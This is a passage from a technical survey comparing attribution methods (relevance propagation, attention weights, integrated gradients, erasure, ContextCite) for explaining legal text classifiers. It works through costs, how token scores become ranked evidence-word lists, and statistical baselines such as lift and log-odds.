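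AttnLRP needs only one forward and one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes such scores as the input times a modified gradient, so the method is close to gradient × input. Until recently, programmers had to rewrite the rules for each type of network. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) avoids this by applying the rules to the record of operations that software libraries already keep for computing gradients.

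The main objection to LRP is that its scores can depend on how a network carries out a calculation, even when the result is the same. You and colleagues show this with their product of 2, 3 and 4. AttnLRP's rule for products gives the numbers scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies the last two first. Similarly, in the toy classifier, the rule for linear layers gives "detained" a score of 0 if the network computes min(1, a + b) as 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), but 0.5 if it computes it as a + b − max(0, a + b − 1).

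Some versions also leave out parts of the model. Early ones skipped the blocks between attention layers, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing versions ignore the numbers that encode a token's position, so the shares no longer add up. The versions also give different results. On short film-review sentences, You and colleagues found a correlation with erasure of 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. The correlation for integrated gradients was close to zero.

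### Attention weights

Attention weights look like importance scores, and they are the cheapest candidates of all, because the model computes them anyway. Attention rollout combines them across layers. It averages the weights of a layer's attention heads (parallel sets of weights, 12 per layer in BERT) into a matrix Ā, adds the identity matrix I for the part of each vector that bypasses attention, and multiplies:

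Rₖ = (I + Āₖ) · Rₖ₋₁

The row for the start marker then gives a score for each input token.

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reported that attention weights in older, recurrent networks often disagreed with word scores from gradients and erasure, and that very different weights could lead to nearly the same prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for one text at a time, which doesn't show that a trained model would work with such weights. They also described conditions under which attention can be informative.

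There are two more specific reasons to doubt attention weights in legal classifiers. First, as Achtibat and colleagues point out, the weights don't refer to any particular output. A model that scores ten articles at once has a single set of weights, which would give the same evidence words for an article on torture as for one on tax. Second, a comma's vector can carry information from the rest of the passage, so strong attention to the comma doesn't mean that punctuation matters.

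Experiments with generative models suggest a way to make use of attention. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found that averaged attention did almost as well as their own method on one model, Llama-3-8B, and badly on another, Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, then gave each head h in each layer ℓ its own coefficient θ:

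score(s) = Σ_ℓ Σ_h θ_ℓh · Attention_ℓh(s)

AT2 scores the parts of a text using the model's attention weights, with a coefficient for each attention head. The coefficients were chosen to best predict the effects of removing random parts of many training texts. AT2 can then score a new text without any removals, and it did about as well as methods that need many. So attention weights contain usable information, but averaging the heads can hide it, and removals were needed to find the useful heads.

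### Costs for a 512-token document

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) also uses this estimate. For BERT with 512 tokens, the total is 0.11 trillion operations. The times below assume that a graphics processor sustains 50 trillion operations a second and that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. These times are rough, but the ratios between them are more reliable.

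| Method | Passes per document | Time for 1,000 documents | Toy scores for "detained", "custody", "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 forward | 2 seconds | not determined by f |
| Gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 7 seconds | 0, 0, 0.01 |
| Relevance propagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | 7 seconds | depends on the network |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 of each | 2 to 34 minutes | 0.5, 0.5, 0.01 |
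| Erasure | 513 forward | 19 minutes | 0, 0, 0.01 |
| LIME, 1,000 copies | 1,000 forward | 38 minutes | 0.5, 0.5, 0.01 if half the words go |
| Shapley values, 100 orders | about 51,200 forward | 32 hours | 0.5, 0.5, 0.01 |

Erasure is feasible at this size, despite its reputation for requiring too much compute. It needs less compute than integrated gradients with 300 steps, and the two need the same amount at about 170 steps. Erasure also gives the effects on all ten articles at once, whereas gradient methods need a separate backward pass for each label.

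Erasure takes longer on longer documents because they need more runs and each run takes longer. For 1,000 documents of 8,192 tokens each, the limit of the newest legal BERT models, erasure would take more than three days with a model of the same size. Integrated gradients with 300 steps would take about nine hours.

### What to score in a generative model

With a generative model, the researcher first has to choose which probability to explain. The usual choice is the log-probability of the answer y given the prompt x, summed over the answer's tokens, as in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025):

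log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If removing a paragraph lowers the probability of the answer "violation" from 0.80 to 0.50, the paragraph scores log 0.80 − log 0.50 = 0.47. For classification, it is often better to measure the effect on the difference between the log-probabilities of "violation" and "no violation". Otherwise, an instruction such as "answer in one or two words" can score highly just by making the model use the expected format.

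*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* also leaves out punctuation and formatting marks before it assigns scores, to focus on meaningful words. That may suit its purpose, but a study that did the same could not detect a legal model's reliance on punctuation.

When the output is a whole passage, its total log-probability depends on both the legal conclusion and the phrasing. ContextCite can instead explain a single statement, using the statement's probability given the prompt and everything the model has written so far. But the written text can be redundant with the prompt. If the model's reasoning already states that the applicant spent eight months in custody, removing that fact from the prompt may have no effect on the conclusion. AT2 can score parts of the written reasoning as well as parts of the prompt, but a researcher would then have to trace the reasoning back to the facts.

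The model may also have learned the answer in training. A famous Strasbourg judgment is probably in the training data, in which case every sentence of the facts could score close to zero. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tries to separate what the model learned in training from what it takes from the prompt. It compares each passage's share of the total positive effect with the share it would have if all passages contributed equally, and attributes passages below that level mainly to training. This rule is crude for legal facts, because if one paragraph dominates, the others fall below the threshold even if the answer came from the text.

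### Sentences instead of tokens

Most work on large models scores sentences because they are easier to read than isolated words and far fewer. A statement of facts of median length has about 40 sentences at 25 words each, so erasure takes about 41 runs instead of about a thousand.

A researcher who already has token scores can combine them into sentence scores. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the scores between all the tokens of one sentence and all the tokens of another. However, averaging penalises long sentences. If one word in a 30-word sentence scores 0.6 and the rest score zero, the sentence scores only 0.02.

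ContextCite works with sentences from the start, in much the same way as LIME:

1. It removes a random half or so of the sentences and computes the probability p of the original response, then repeats this with other random selections.
2. It converts each p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
3. It fits a linear model with a penalty (LASSO) that sets small coefficients to zero.
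4. It uses the remaining coefficients as sentence scores.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, because usually only a handful of sentences matter for a given statement. If the relevant facts in a legal document are spread over dozens of sentences, 32 runs may be too few. Each run leaves out about half the text, so the method gives credit to repeated facts, as LIME does with the same setting.

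ContextCite looks for the sentences that led the model to its statement, which aren't necessarily the ones that support it. If a model misreads a date and wrongly concludes that a detention was too long, the sentence with the date should score highly even though it doesn't support that conclusion. That would help a lawyer find the cause of the mistake, but it makes the scores unsuitable as citations.

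Liu and colleagues speed up erasure itself. A generative model reads from left to right, so the software can reuse its computation for the text before the removed sentence, which saves about half the work. This doesn't work for Legal-BERT, which reads in both directions. Liu and colleagues also score whole paragraphs first and then only the sentences in the highest-scoring ones, and they use a small model from the same family in place of the large one. Together these steps can make erasure over 300 times faster.

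The step from paragraphs to sentences assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. This fails in the toy example, where the separate effects sum to 0 but the joint effect is 1. On Hotpot QA, a set of questions about encyclopedia articles, the correlation between paragraph effects and these sums was 0.97. The assumption could hold less well for repetitive legal facts, so anyone using the method on judgments should check it on a sample first.

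*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) proves that the number of runs doesn't have to grow with the length of the text if the model's output changes smoothly enough as tokens are faded out. Under that condition, its algorithm estimates all erasure scores to within an error ε using a number of runs proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε. The paper also proves that no algorithm of this general type can do fundamentally better.

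This result is impressive for finding a few influential tokens in a very long text, but less useful for listing the top 5%. In the invented case from the first section, "detention" scored 0.40 and the commas 0.002. Setting ε = 0.05 is accurate enough to find "detention", and the formula gives about 35 model runs, times an unknown constant. To tell the commas apart, ε would have to be below 0.002, where the formula gives more than 1,200, and masking all 512 tokens one by one takes less computation. A faster estimate of erasure also misses the effect of repeated words, as erasure itself does.

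### When only the text output is available

Some companies give access only to a model's text, not its probabilities, so researchers can't use gradients, relevance propagation or attention weights. They can still use erasure, because they can estimate a probability by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) estimates probabilities this way to detect which model wrote a text.

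The number of calls rises quickly as the effects get smaller and the text is divided more finely. Detecting a drop of 0.20 in a probability near 0.5, with a standard error half that size, takes about 50 answers per version of the text, or about 2,000 calls for 40 sentences. A drop of 0.02 takes about 5,000 answers per version, so scoring 512 tokens at that precision would take over 2.5 million calls. In practice, this method can score only sentences or paragraphs with large effects.

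Scoring is also harder when the model answers in free text, because two answers can differ in wording but agree in substance. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that existing Shapley and gradient methods need a fixed answer format or a known correct answer, and tries to extend the idea of a gradient to open-ended output. For legal classification, it is simpler to make the model choose from a list of labels.

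*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) explains a closed model's responses without calling that model at the time of explanation. It trains a second model on pairs of prompts and responses to score how well their sentences fit together, then uses it to identify the prompt sentences with the most influence on this second model. The resulting scores describe the closed model only as far as the second model matches it, and a sentence could rank highly just because it is about the same subject as the response.

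### Choosing a method

For a classifier of BERT's size, computing time is rarely a good reason to use a weak method. Integrated gradients with an all-zero reference input and 300 steps are a reasonable default for ranking words in repetitive documents such as statements of facts, provided the scores add up as completeness requires. Erasure is better for questions about specific words, such as whether the prediction would stay the same without any mention of detention, and the researcher should then remove all the related words together. Running both methods on the same 1,000 documents takes about an hour. If a word ranks highly under integrated gradients but not under erasure, it may well be one that the text repeats.

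AttnLRP suits very large collections or long documents, ideally after a comparison with a slower method on a few hundred documents. Shapley values are practical when there are few parts to score. Ten paragraphs have only 1,024 subsets, so even exact values are feasible to compute. Averaged attention weights are hard to recommend for finding evidence words, regardless of how much compute is available.

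With an open generative model, ContextCite with 32 to 256 runs is a good start for a few documents. AT2 suits thousands of documents better because the computation needed to train it is spread over all of them. If the model is only available as a paid service, the researcher can fix the possible answers in advance, remove one paragraph at a time and spend the budget on running each prompt several times.

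## Turning scores into a list of top-ranked words

An attribution method returns one or more numbers for every token. A researcher has to make about eight decisions to turn these numbers into a list such as "the, of, court", and published studies make them differently. An invented example shows how much these decisions affect the list. A classifier receives the sentence "The police beat the handcuffed applicant." and an attribution method scores each token for Article 3. The tokenizer has split "handcuffed" into "hand", "cuff" and "ed".

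| Word | Token scores | Filtered list | Unfiltered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| the (twice) | 0.06, 0.06 | removed | 0.12 |
| police | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| beat | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| handcuffed | 0.08, 0.12, 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| applicant | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| full stop | 0.02 | removed | 0.02 |

For the filtered list, the researcher removes punctuation and stop words (very common words on a standard list), adds up the scores of each word's pieces and keeps the sign. The top three words are "handcuffed", "beat" and "police". For the unfiltered list, the researcher keeps all words and punctuation, averages the scores of each word's pieces, ignores the sign and adds up the scores of repeated words. The top three are "beat", "applicant" and "the". Both lists come from the same scores, and each of these choices is reasonable.

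### Merging numbers into words

Gradient methods produce 768 numbers per token, one for each dimension of the embedding. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares two ways of combining them, the mean and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). The mean keeps the sign, but the L2 norm is never negative, so it can't distinguish a word that supports a label from one that counts against it.

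The scores of a word's pieces also have to be combined. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds them up, so the word scores have the same total as the token scores. This can favour rare words, which tend to have more pieces. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, divide the sum by the number of pieces to prevent that, but a word then ranks lower if only one of its pieces matters. *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) takes the score of the highest-scoring piece, which ignores any pieces with negative scores. In the example, "handcuffed" gets 0.24 from the sum, 0.08 from the average and 0.12 from the highest-scoring piece.

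Erasure can avoid the choice by masking all the pieces of a word at once. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that removing whole words gave much more consistent scores than combining scores for smaller units. That result is for audio, but masking whole words is also easy with text.

### Special markers

The start and end markers are easy to drop, but the marker for text outside the vocabulary is harder to handle because it stands for something the author wrote. Chen and colleagues' chart of evidence words for Task A includes both this marker and the fragment "s". Belew prints a passage as the same model receives it, in which a possessive has become the name, the unknown marker and a separate "s". The two chart entries may therefore come largely from words like "applicant's", although other characters missing from the vocabulary produce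 the same marker.

### Signs and labels

*Linguistic Features in German BERT* (Beyer and Frassinelli, 2025) kept the top 10% of tokens with positive scores, and only from correctly classified newspaper texts. Its lists therefore show words that supported a right answer, but not words that led to mistakes. *TopEx* (2023) uses absolute values, so its lists can also include words that lowered the score. For Article 5, "released" might be such a word, and a list without plus or minus signs would make it look like evidence of a violation.

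The researcher also has to decide which label to explain. Chen and colleagues scored words for the true label. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, used the predicted label on Strasbourg cases, because the true label isn't available when a model is deployed. The two labels differ when the model is wrong. If it predicts a violation of Article 6 but the court found a violation of Article 3, scoring words for the true label picks out those that support Article 3, which the model didn't predict.

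Scoring every label avoids this problem but produces ten rankings per document in Task A. Pooling them could count the same comma up to ten times per document. Separate lists for each article are better, and they show whether "detention" ranks highly for Article 5 in particular.

### Where to cut the ranking

The simplest cutoff is a fixed number of words, k. Another option is to keep every word that scores above a threshold, but scores tend to be smaller in longer texts, so fewer words pass (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023, *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*). Keeping a fixed percentage of the words adjusts for length, but it assumes that longer texts have proportionally more important words. At 5%, the list for a 984-word case has 49 words, even if only three had any effect.

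A cutoff that is too low leaves out important words, while one that is too high adds unimportant ones. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) warns that too high a cutoff also makes different attribution methods seem to agree more than they do.

Kamp and colleagues let the scores determine k. They keep a token if it scores higher than both neighbours and higher than the text's average. On sentence pairs averaging 21 tokens, this selected 4.5 tokens with a version of SHAP and 7.3 with integrated gradients, while human annotators had highlighted about 4. This similarity is weak evidence for the rule, because random scores would also select a similar number. If the scores were random and symmetrically distributed, a token would pass both tests with probability 7/24 (29%), which gives about 5.5 tokens at that length. In a 984-word statement of facts,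 random scores would select about 290 words, so the rule may suit short sentences but is hard to recommend for judgments.

Namazov and colleagues selected passages of at least five consecutive tokens, since a single token is unlikely to be a meaningful reason. Passages are easier for a lawyer to assess but unsuitable for counting word types. Nearly any five-word stretch of English contains a function word, so function words would dominate the counts even if the model did not rely on them.

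### Counting, adding up or averaging

Combining the selections from many documents introduces another bias. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) studies this with Anchor, a method that flags a word if the prediction usually stays the same when that word is kept and other words are replaced at random. Let A⁺ be the number of times the method flags a word and A⁻ the number of times it doesn't. Ranking by A⁺ favours frequent words, which collect many accidental flags. Ranking by the selection rate, A⁺/(A⁺ + A⁻), favours rare words, because a word that occurs once and is flagged has a perfect rate.

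Both biases are obvious in their results for toy reviews that the classifier labelled as not spam. Ranking by count gave "not, but, it, the, disappointment, to, this, broke, was, small". Ranking by selection rate gave rare words such as "narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains". Chen and colleagues used essentially the same count for Legal-BERT, so a list led by "the" and "of" is to be expected.

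Mor and colleagues propose a compromise, which assumes that a share α of the flags are genuine. With α = 0.5, a word's score before smoothing is

2 × (its share of all flagged words) − (its share of all unflagged words)

Suppose "the" makes up 4% of flagged words and 6% of unflagged ones, while "broke" makes up 2% and 0.1%. "The" has twice as many flags, but it scores 2% and "broke" scores 3.9%. The correction can still leave common words near the top of the list. If "the" makes up 6% of both groups, it scores 6% and still ranks above "broke". For the toy reviews, "not", "but" and "it" stayed in the top ten.

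To compare the rankings, Mor and colleagues deleted each ranking's top 20 words from the reviews and measured how far the predicted scores fell. The selection rate did worst, and the count did about as well as the compromise. But this measure favours common words because it averages over all reviews, including those that contain none of the deleted words.

*Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* limits the influence of rare words in other ways. It averages a word's scores within each class, drops words that occur in too few documents, and repeats the procedure with reshuffled data and a newly trained model. It then keeps only the words that appear in a large enough share of the runs. This last step is worth copying, because a word that appears in only one of ten runs is weak evidence about the task.

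### Removing stop words

The list of top-ranked words depends as much on when a researcher removes stop words as on whether they remove them. Suppose half of the 984 words in a case are stop words, as are 40 of the 49 words in the top 5%. Removing stop words after the cutoff leaves nine words, while removing them before it leaves 492 candidates, of which the top 5% is 25 words. If the researcher instead deletes stop words from the text before classification, the model classifies a different document and may make a different prediction.

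Standard stop-word lists also contain words that matter in law. The list Belew used, from the software library NLTK, includes "not" and "no". Removing them strips the negation from "no longer good law", a phrase judges use when they overrule a case. A study of function words has to keep them, but it could publish the full ranking and a filtered one side by side.

### Long documents

Truncation affects about 80% of the Strasbourg training cases and can keep most of a document's words off the list. El Kacemi and colleagues kept the first and last 256 tokens, so the model received at most 52% of a median-length case and 1.4% of the longest one, even if every word was a single token. They justify keeping the end by saying that it contains "closing legal reasoning", but this dataset consists of fact paragraphs. Facts about the violation itself could easily be in the missing middle.

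Splitting a case into chunks keeps all of its text. Namazov and colleagues used 512-token chunks and had the model combine information across them to make one prediction per case. Beyer and Frassinelli instead classified each chunk of about 500 tokens separately, so the scores for each chunk refer to that chunk's own prediction. Some chunks may contain little about the article's topic.

The researcher then has to choose whether to apply the cutoff to each chunk or to the whole document. Suppose a 5,000-token case is split into ten equal chunks, and all 40 of its high-scoring legal words are in one chunk. A cutoff of 5% per chunk keeps 25 of these words and 225 words from the other nine chunks, where nothing scored highly. A cutoff of 5% for the whole document also keeps 250 words, but includes all 40 legal words. Applying the cutoff to each chunk can therefore add function words to the list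 even though the scores haven't changed.

### Belew's comparison of four models

Belew (2025) shows how tokenizers affect these lists. The study compares four BERT-sized models on the overruling sentences and CaseHOLD, using integrated gradients with an all-zero reference input. The first is ordinary BERT with extra training on Wikipedia. The second, Zheng and colleagues' LegalBERT, is BERT with further training on US court decisions. The third, their CaseLaw-BERT, was trained only on those decisions. The fourth is Chalkidis and colleagues' Legal-BERT, the model in the 2024 study. The last two columns give the sum of all token scores, averaged over test examples.

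| Model | F1, overruling | F1, CaseHOLD | Attribution sum, overruling | Attribution sum, CaseHOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.962 | 0.620 | 0.54 | −3.53 |
| LegalBERT (Zheng) | 0.970 | 0.681 | 0.62 | −1.35 |
| CaseLaw-BERT | 0.970 | 0.687 | 1.84 | −0.62 |
| Legal-BERT (Chalkidis) | 0.965 | 0.661 | 1.63 | −0.05 |

All four models do well on the overruling sentences. Of the 5,314 CaseHOLD test questions in Belew's split, 2,623 were answered correctly by all four models and 4,345 by at least one. Belew suggests that combining the models might get close to 80%. A combination that picks one model's answer to each question could get at most 4,345 right, and only if it picked a correct model whenever there was one.

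BERT and LegalBERT share a tokenizer, so there are three different vocabularies, which together contain 57,863 distinct tokens. The same word can therefore appear in different forms in different models' lists. For example, BERT's tokenizer splits "appellant" into two pieces, "habeas" into three and "circumstantial" into five. CaseLaw-BERT's vocabulary lacks the full stop, the comma and brackets, and in Belew's printed example unknown markers replace the punctuation. A ranking for this model therefore couldn't list the comma by name, even if the model relied on it.

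Belew rejoins the split words and counts how often tokens occur in CaseHOLD. Removing stop words from the most frequent tokens leaves words such as "evidence" and "trial", which Belew calls clear signifiers of legal topics. These words do signal legal topics, but this step uses only frequencies and a stop-word list, so it doesn't show that any model relies on them. The attribution scores are less clear-cut, since most are close to zero for both stop words and legal words, with a skew towards negative values. Among the larger scores, those for the "v" in case names are often negative, while those for "court" are more evenly balanced between positive and negative.

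The study's F1 scores suggest that pretraining on legal text explains the gain in accuracy better than the tokenizers do, although the study itself attributes most of the differences between the models to their tokenizers. BERT and LegalBERT have the same tokenizer, yet their F1 scores on CaseHOLD differ by 0.061, nearly the whole range of 0.067 across the four models. LegalBERT and CaseLaw-BERT have different tokenizers and differ by only 0.006. The tokenizer still determines which strings can appear in a list of evidence words.

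### Negative sums for correct answers

On CaseHOLD, correct answers mostly have negative sums and wrong answers positive ones, especially with BERT. This is puzzling because completeness means that each sum is the output for the text minus the output for the reference input, so a correct, confident answer should usually have a positive sum, as on the overruling sentences. Belew writes that the gradient's direction reverses between correct and incorrect examples, but this describes the pattern without explaining it, since the integrated gradients calculation doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct.

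Part of the answer may be that CaseHOLD's five raw scores matter only relative to one another. Suppose every option scores 4 on the reference input, and on the real text the right option scores 1 and the other four score −2. The right option's attributions then sum to 1 − 4 = −3, but the softmax still gives it a probability of 83%. So a correct answer can have a negative sum, though this doesn't explain why correct answers would have lower sums than wrong ones.

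The software may instead have attributed the training loss, which falls as the true answer becomes more probable. If the reference input makes all five options equally likely, its loss is ln 5, or 1.61. When the true answer gets a probability of 0.90, the loss is 0.11 and the scores sum to 0.11 − 1.61 = −1.50. When it gets only 0.05, the loss is 3.00 and the sum is +1.39. These signs match Belew's, but no sum could be lower than −1.61 under this assumption, and BERT's average is −3.53, so the explanation would also need some rescaling of the scores.

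Comparing the sum with the two outputs for a single question would probably show whether the sign is reversed. This check needs to come before the ranking, because a reversed sign would put the words that counted against the answer at the top. For multiple-choice tasks, it would also help to explain the right option's lead over the others instead of its raw score.

### Averaging over word sequences

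A list of single words misses phrases such as "no longer good law". *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace* (Rodriguez Perez, 2023) used integrated gradients to rank n-grams, sequences of n tokens, in online escort advertisements. It adds up the token scores within each occurrence of a sequence, then averages these sums over all its occurrences. If a sequence occurs three times with sums of 0.1, −0.8 and 1.2, its average is 0.17 and its standard deviation is 0.82. Longer sequences tend to get higher scores because their sums include more tokens, so scores are only comparable between sequences of the same length.

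The ten highest-scoring six-token sequences each occurred only once in the sample. Rodriguez Perez then set a minimum of about ten occurrences and found that the placeholder for a phone number had a strong influence. This influence came from the labelling. Rodriguez Perez had no expert labels, and so marked groups of linked advertisements as risky using criteria that included having two or more phone numbers. The ranking revealed this shortcut, which a researcher who routinely drops placeholders would have missed.

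The study's formula divides each token's summed score by the length (norm) of that token's own 768-number vector. Taken literally, this removes the size of the effect, since multiplying all of a token's values by a hundred leaves its score unchanged.

### What a paper should report

To reproduce a list of evidence words, another researcher needs:

- the exact model and tokenizer, and the number of training runs
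- which part of each document the model read, and how the authors split long texts
- the attribution method, the reference input or masking procedure, and the output it explains (raw score, probability or loss)
- the label scored, including the rule for documents with several labels or none
- how the authors merged embedding dimensions and word pieces, and which special markers they dropped
- whether the ranking uses positive, negative or absolute scores
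- the cutoff, and whether it applies per chunk, per document or to the whole collection
- whether the final order reflects counts, sums or averages, with any minimum frequency
- the stop-word list and the stage at which the authors applied it
- the token scores themselves, so that others can try different choices

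## Comparing the list with the training data

"The" ranks first both among Legal-BERT's evidence words and in the word counts of its training set, but it would also rank first in a random draw of words. A researcher therefore has to compare the evidence words with a random draw, as well as with the training data, to learn anything about the model.

### What a random draw looks like

Suppose an attribution method scores 1,000,000 test tokens and keeps the top 5%, or 50,000 tokens. The table shows four words from this invented test set.

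| Word | Occurrences | Selected | Expected by chance | Selection rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 70,000 | 2,100 | 3,500 | 3% | 0.6 |
| of | 35,000 | 1,400 | 1,750 | 4% | 0.8 |
| court | 5,000 | 500 | 250 | 10% | 2 |
| detention | 1,000 | 400 | 50 | 40% | 8 |

Picking words at random would select about 5% of each word's occurrences, so the number of times each word was picked would be roughly proportional to its frequency in the test set. The test and training documents come from the same court and use common words at similar rates, so these counts would also roughly track the word frequencies in the training data.

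Lift compares a word's selection rate with the rate for all words:

lift(w) = (k_w / n_w) / (K / N)

Here the method selected k_w of the word's n_w occurrences and K of all N tokens. It selected 40% of the occurrences of "detention" and 5% of all tokens, so "detention" has a lift of 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, meaning it was selected eight times as often as expected by chance. "The" has a lift of 0.6, so it was selected 40% less often than expected. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. In a random draw, the standard deviation of the count would be about 56 for "the" and about 7 for "detention". The actual count for "the" is 25 standard deviations below its expected value, and the count for "detention" is 51 above.

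A bar chart of the selected counts doesn't show any of this, because the bar for "the" is still five times as tall as the bar for "detention". Across the four words, the correlation between how often a word occurs and how often it is selected is 0.995. "The" would also have the tallest bar if its lift were 3, so a chart like the one in the Legal-BERT study can't show whether a model favours function words or avoids them.

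Selection counts also follow word frequency when people do the selecting. Kreiss, Wang and Potts (2020), in *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives*, had several readers rate the suspect's guilt in each of 1,821 American crime reports and highlight the passages behind their rating. The number of times readers highlighted a word correlated with the word's frequency at 0.97, which does not show that they judged guilt by word frequency. Kreiss and colleagues therefore compared selection rates with a chance level of 14.88%. Forms of "confess" were above that level, while "google", "newsletter" and "map" were below it.

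### Shuffling within documents

A single chance level for the whole collection is right only if the method selects the same share of every document. Suppose a researcher keeps the top 50 words from each of two documents, one with 500 tokens and one with 5,000. If a word occurs ten times in each, the expected number of selections by chance is 1 in the short document and 0.1 in the long one, or 1.1 in total. Using the pooled rate of 100 selections per 5,500 tokens, the expected number is only 0.36. The word would therefore appear to have a lift of about 3 even if the method selected words at random.

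A permutation test within documents avoids this mistake:

1. In each document, keep the number of selections but assign them at random to tokens that the method could have selected.
2. Count each word's selections across all documents.
3. Repeat both steps 9,999 times.
4. For a word that the method selected k times, compute p = (1 + the number of shuffles with a count of at least k) / 10,000.

A word's average count over the shuffles is its chance level, which replaces the pooled figure in the formula for lift. The shuffles must leave out any text lost to truncation, and also special markers if the original ranking left them out. The shuffled lists can also serve as a baseline for any measure of similarity between the evidence words and the training data. In the invented example, they would resemble the training data more closely than the real list does.

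With 9,999 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0001, and in a vocabulary of 10,000 words, about one word would reach it by chance. The test also treats every mention of a word as independent evidence. If all 400 selected mentions of "detention" came from 15 long cases, the result would rest on only 15 cases. Resampling whole documents and recomputing the lift each time gives a range that accounts for mentions coming from the same document.

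Very frequent words can also pass the test when the effect is negligible, so the lift is usually more informative than the p-value. If the method selected "the" 3,675 times instead of the expected 3,500, the count would be about three standard deviations above chance, but the lift would be only 1.05.

### Rare words and log-odds with a prior

Lift has the opposite problem of favouring rare words, as the selection rate does. At a 5% cutoff, its maximum is 20. If 15,000 words occur once, a random draw would give about 750 of them a lift of 20, and all of these would rank above "detention".

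*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) describes both problems in a search for words that distinguish Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion. Subtracting one party's word proportions from the other's put "to" at the top of the Democratic list and "the" at the top of the Republican one. Ratios instead favoured obscure words. The odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and its variants.

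They advise against fixing the first problem by deleting stop words. Function words dominate such lists because they are frequent, so deleting them moves other frequent words, such as "Senate", up the list. Deleting stop words also removes "her", which matters in a debate on abortion.

Their solution is to add some prior counts to the real ones and then take the uncertainty of each estimate into account. For evidence words, the two groups are the selected tokens and the rest. Let k_w and r_w be a word's counts in the two groups, K and R the group totals, a_w the word's prior count and A the sum of all prior counts. The difference in log-odds is

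δ_w = log[(k_w + a_w) / (K + A − k_w − a_w)] − log[(r_w + a_w) / (R + A − r_w − a_w)]

The variance of δ_w is approximately 1/(k_w + a_w) + 1/(r_w + a_w). Dividing δ_w by the square root of this variance gives a z-score for ranking the words. The prior counts a_w should be proportional to each word's overall frequency. With A = 10,000 in the invented test set, "the" gets a prior count of 700, "detention" gets 10 and a word that occurs once gets 0.01.

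| Word | Log-odds difference | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| the | −0.45 | −23 |
| detention | 2.38 | 37 |
| a word that occurs once, selected | 7.39 | 0.7 |

The single occurrence has by far the largest log-odds difference, but its z-score is close to zero because one token is very weak evidence. In the Senate speeches, the prior replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" in the top 20 Republican words with stems such as "infant" and "brutal". A larger A pulls all scores closer to zero, so a paper should report the value it chose. It should report each word's lift as well, because these z-scores also grow with frequency.

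### Three comparisons with training data

Once researchers know which words the method selected more often than expected by chance, they can compare these words with the training data. They can check each word's raw frequency in the fine-tuning data, its association with a label there, or its frequency in the pretraining data.

Chen and colleagues compared raw frequency in the fine-tuning data. To test whether a model favours words that were common in training, a researcher could plot lift, rather than counts, against training frequency. The comparison has to hold test frequency constant, because most words have nearly the same frequency in the test and training data. The Strasbourg data make this possible because the training cases are older than the test cases, and some words became more or less common in between. If two words are equally frequent in the test set but one was much more frequent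 in training, a higher lift for that word would be some evidence for the frequency explanation.

Pretraining data have no case labels, so a word's frequency there can't show that the word predicts a violation. The frequency may affect how well the model represents the word and whether the tokenizer keeps it as a single token.

A shortcut is by definition a pattern that predicts the label, so a word can be a shortcut only if it is associated with a label. A researcher can measure this association by splitting the same word counts by label.

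### PMI, LMI and the z-statistic

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a label y occurs with a word w and how often it occurs overall:

PMI(w, y) = log[p(y | w) / p(y)]

Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies this by the probability that a token is w and comes from a text with label y:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log[p(y | w) / p(y)]

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a z-statistic instead. If a share p̂ of a word's n occurrences is in texts with label y, and p₀ is the share expected without any association, then

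z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

The next table applies the three measures, with natural logarithms, to an invented training set of 100,000 tokens in two classes of equal size. ("Represented" was a real shortcut in an older Strasbourg dataset.)

| Word | Occurrences | In class A | PMI | LMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 7,000 | 3,600 (51.4%) | 0.03 | 0.0010 | 2.4 |
| represented | 200 | 190 (95%) | 0.64 | 0.0012 | 12.7 |
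| a word that occurs once | 1 | 1 (100%) | 0.69 | 0.000007 | 1.0 |

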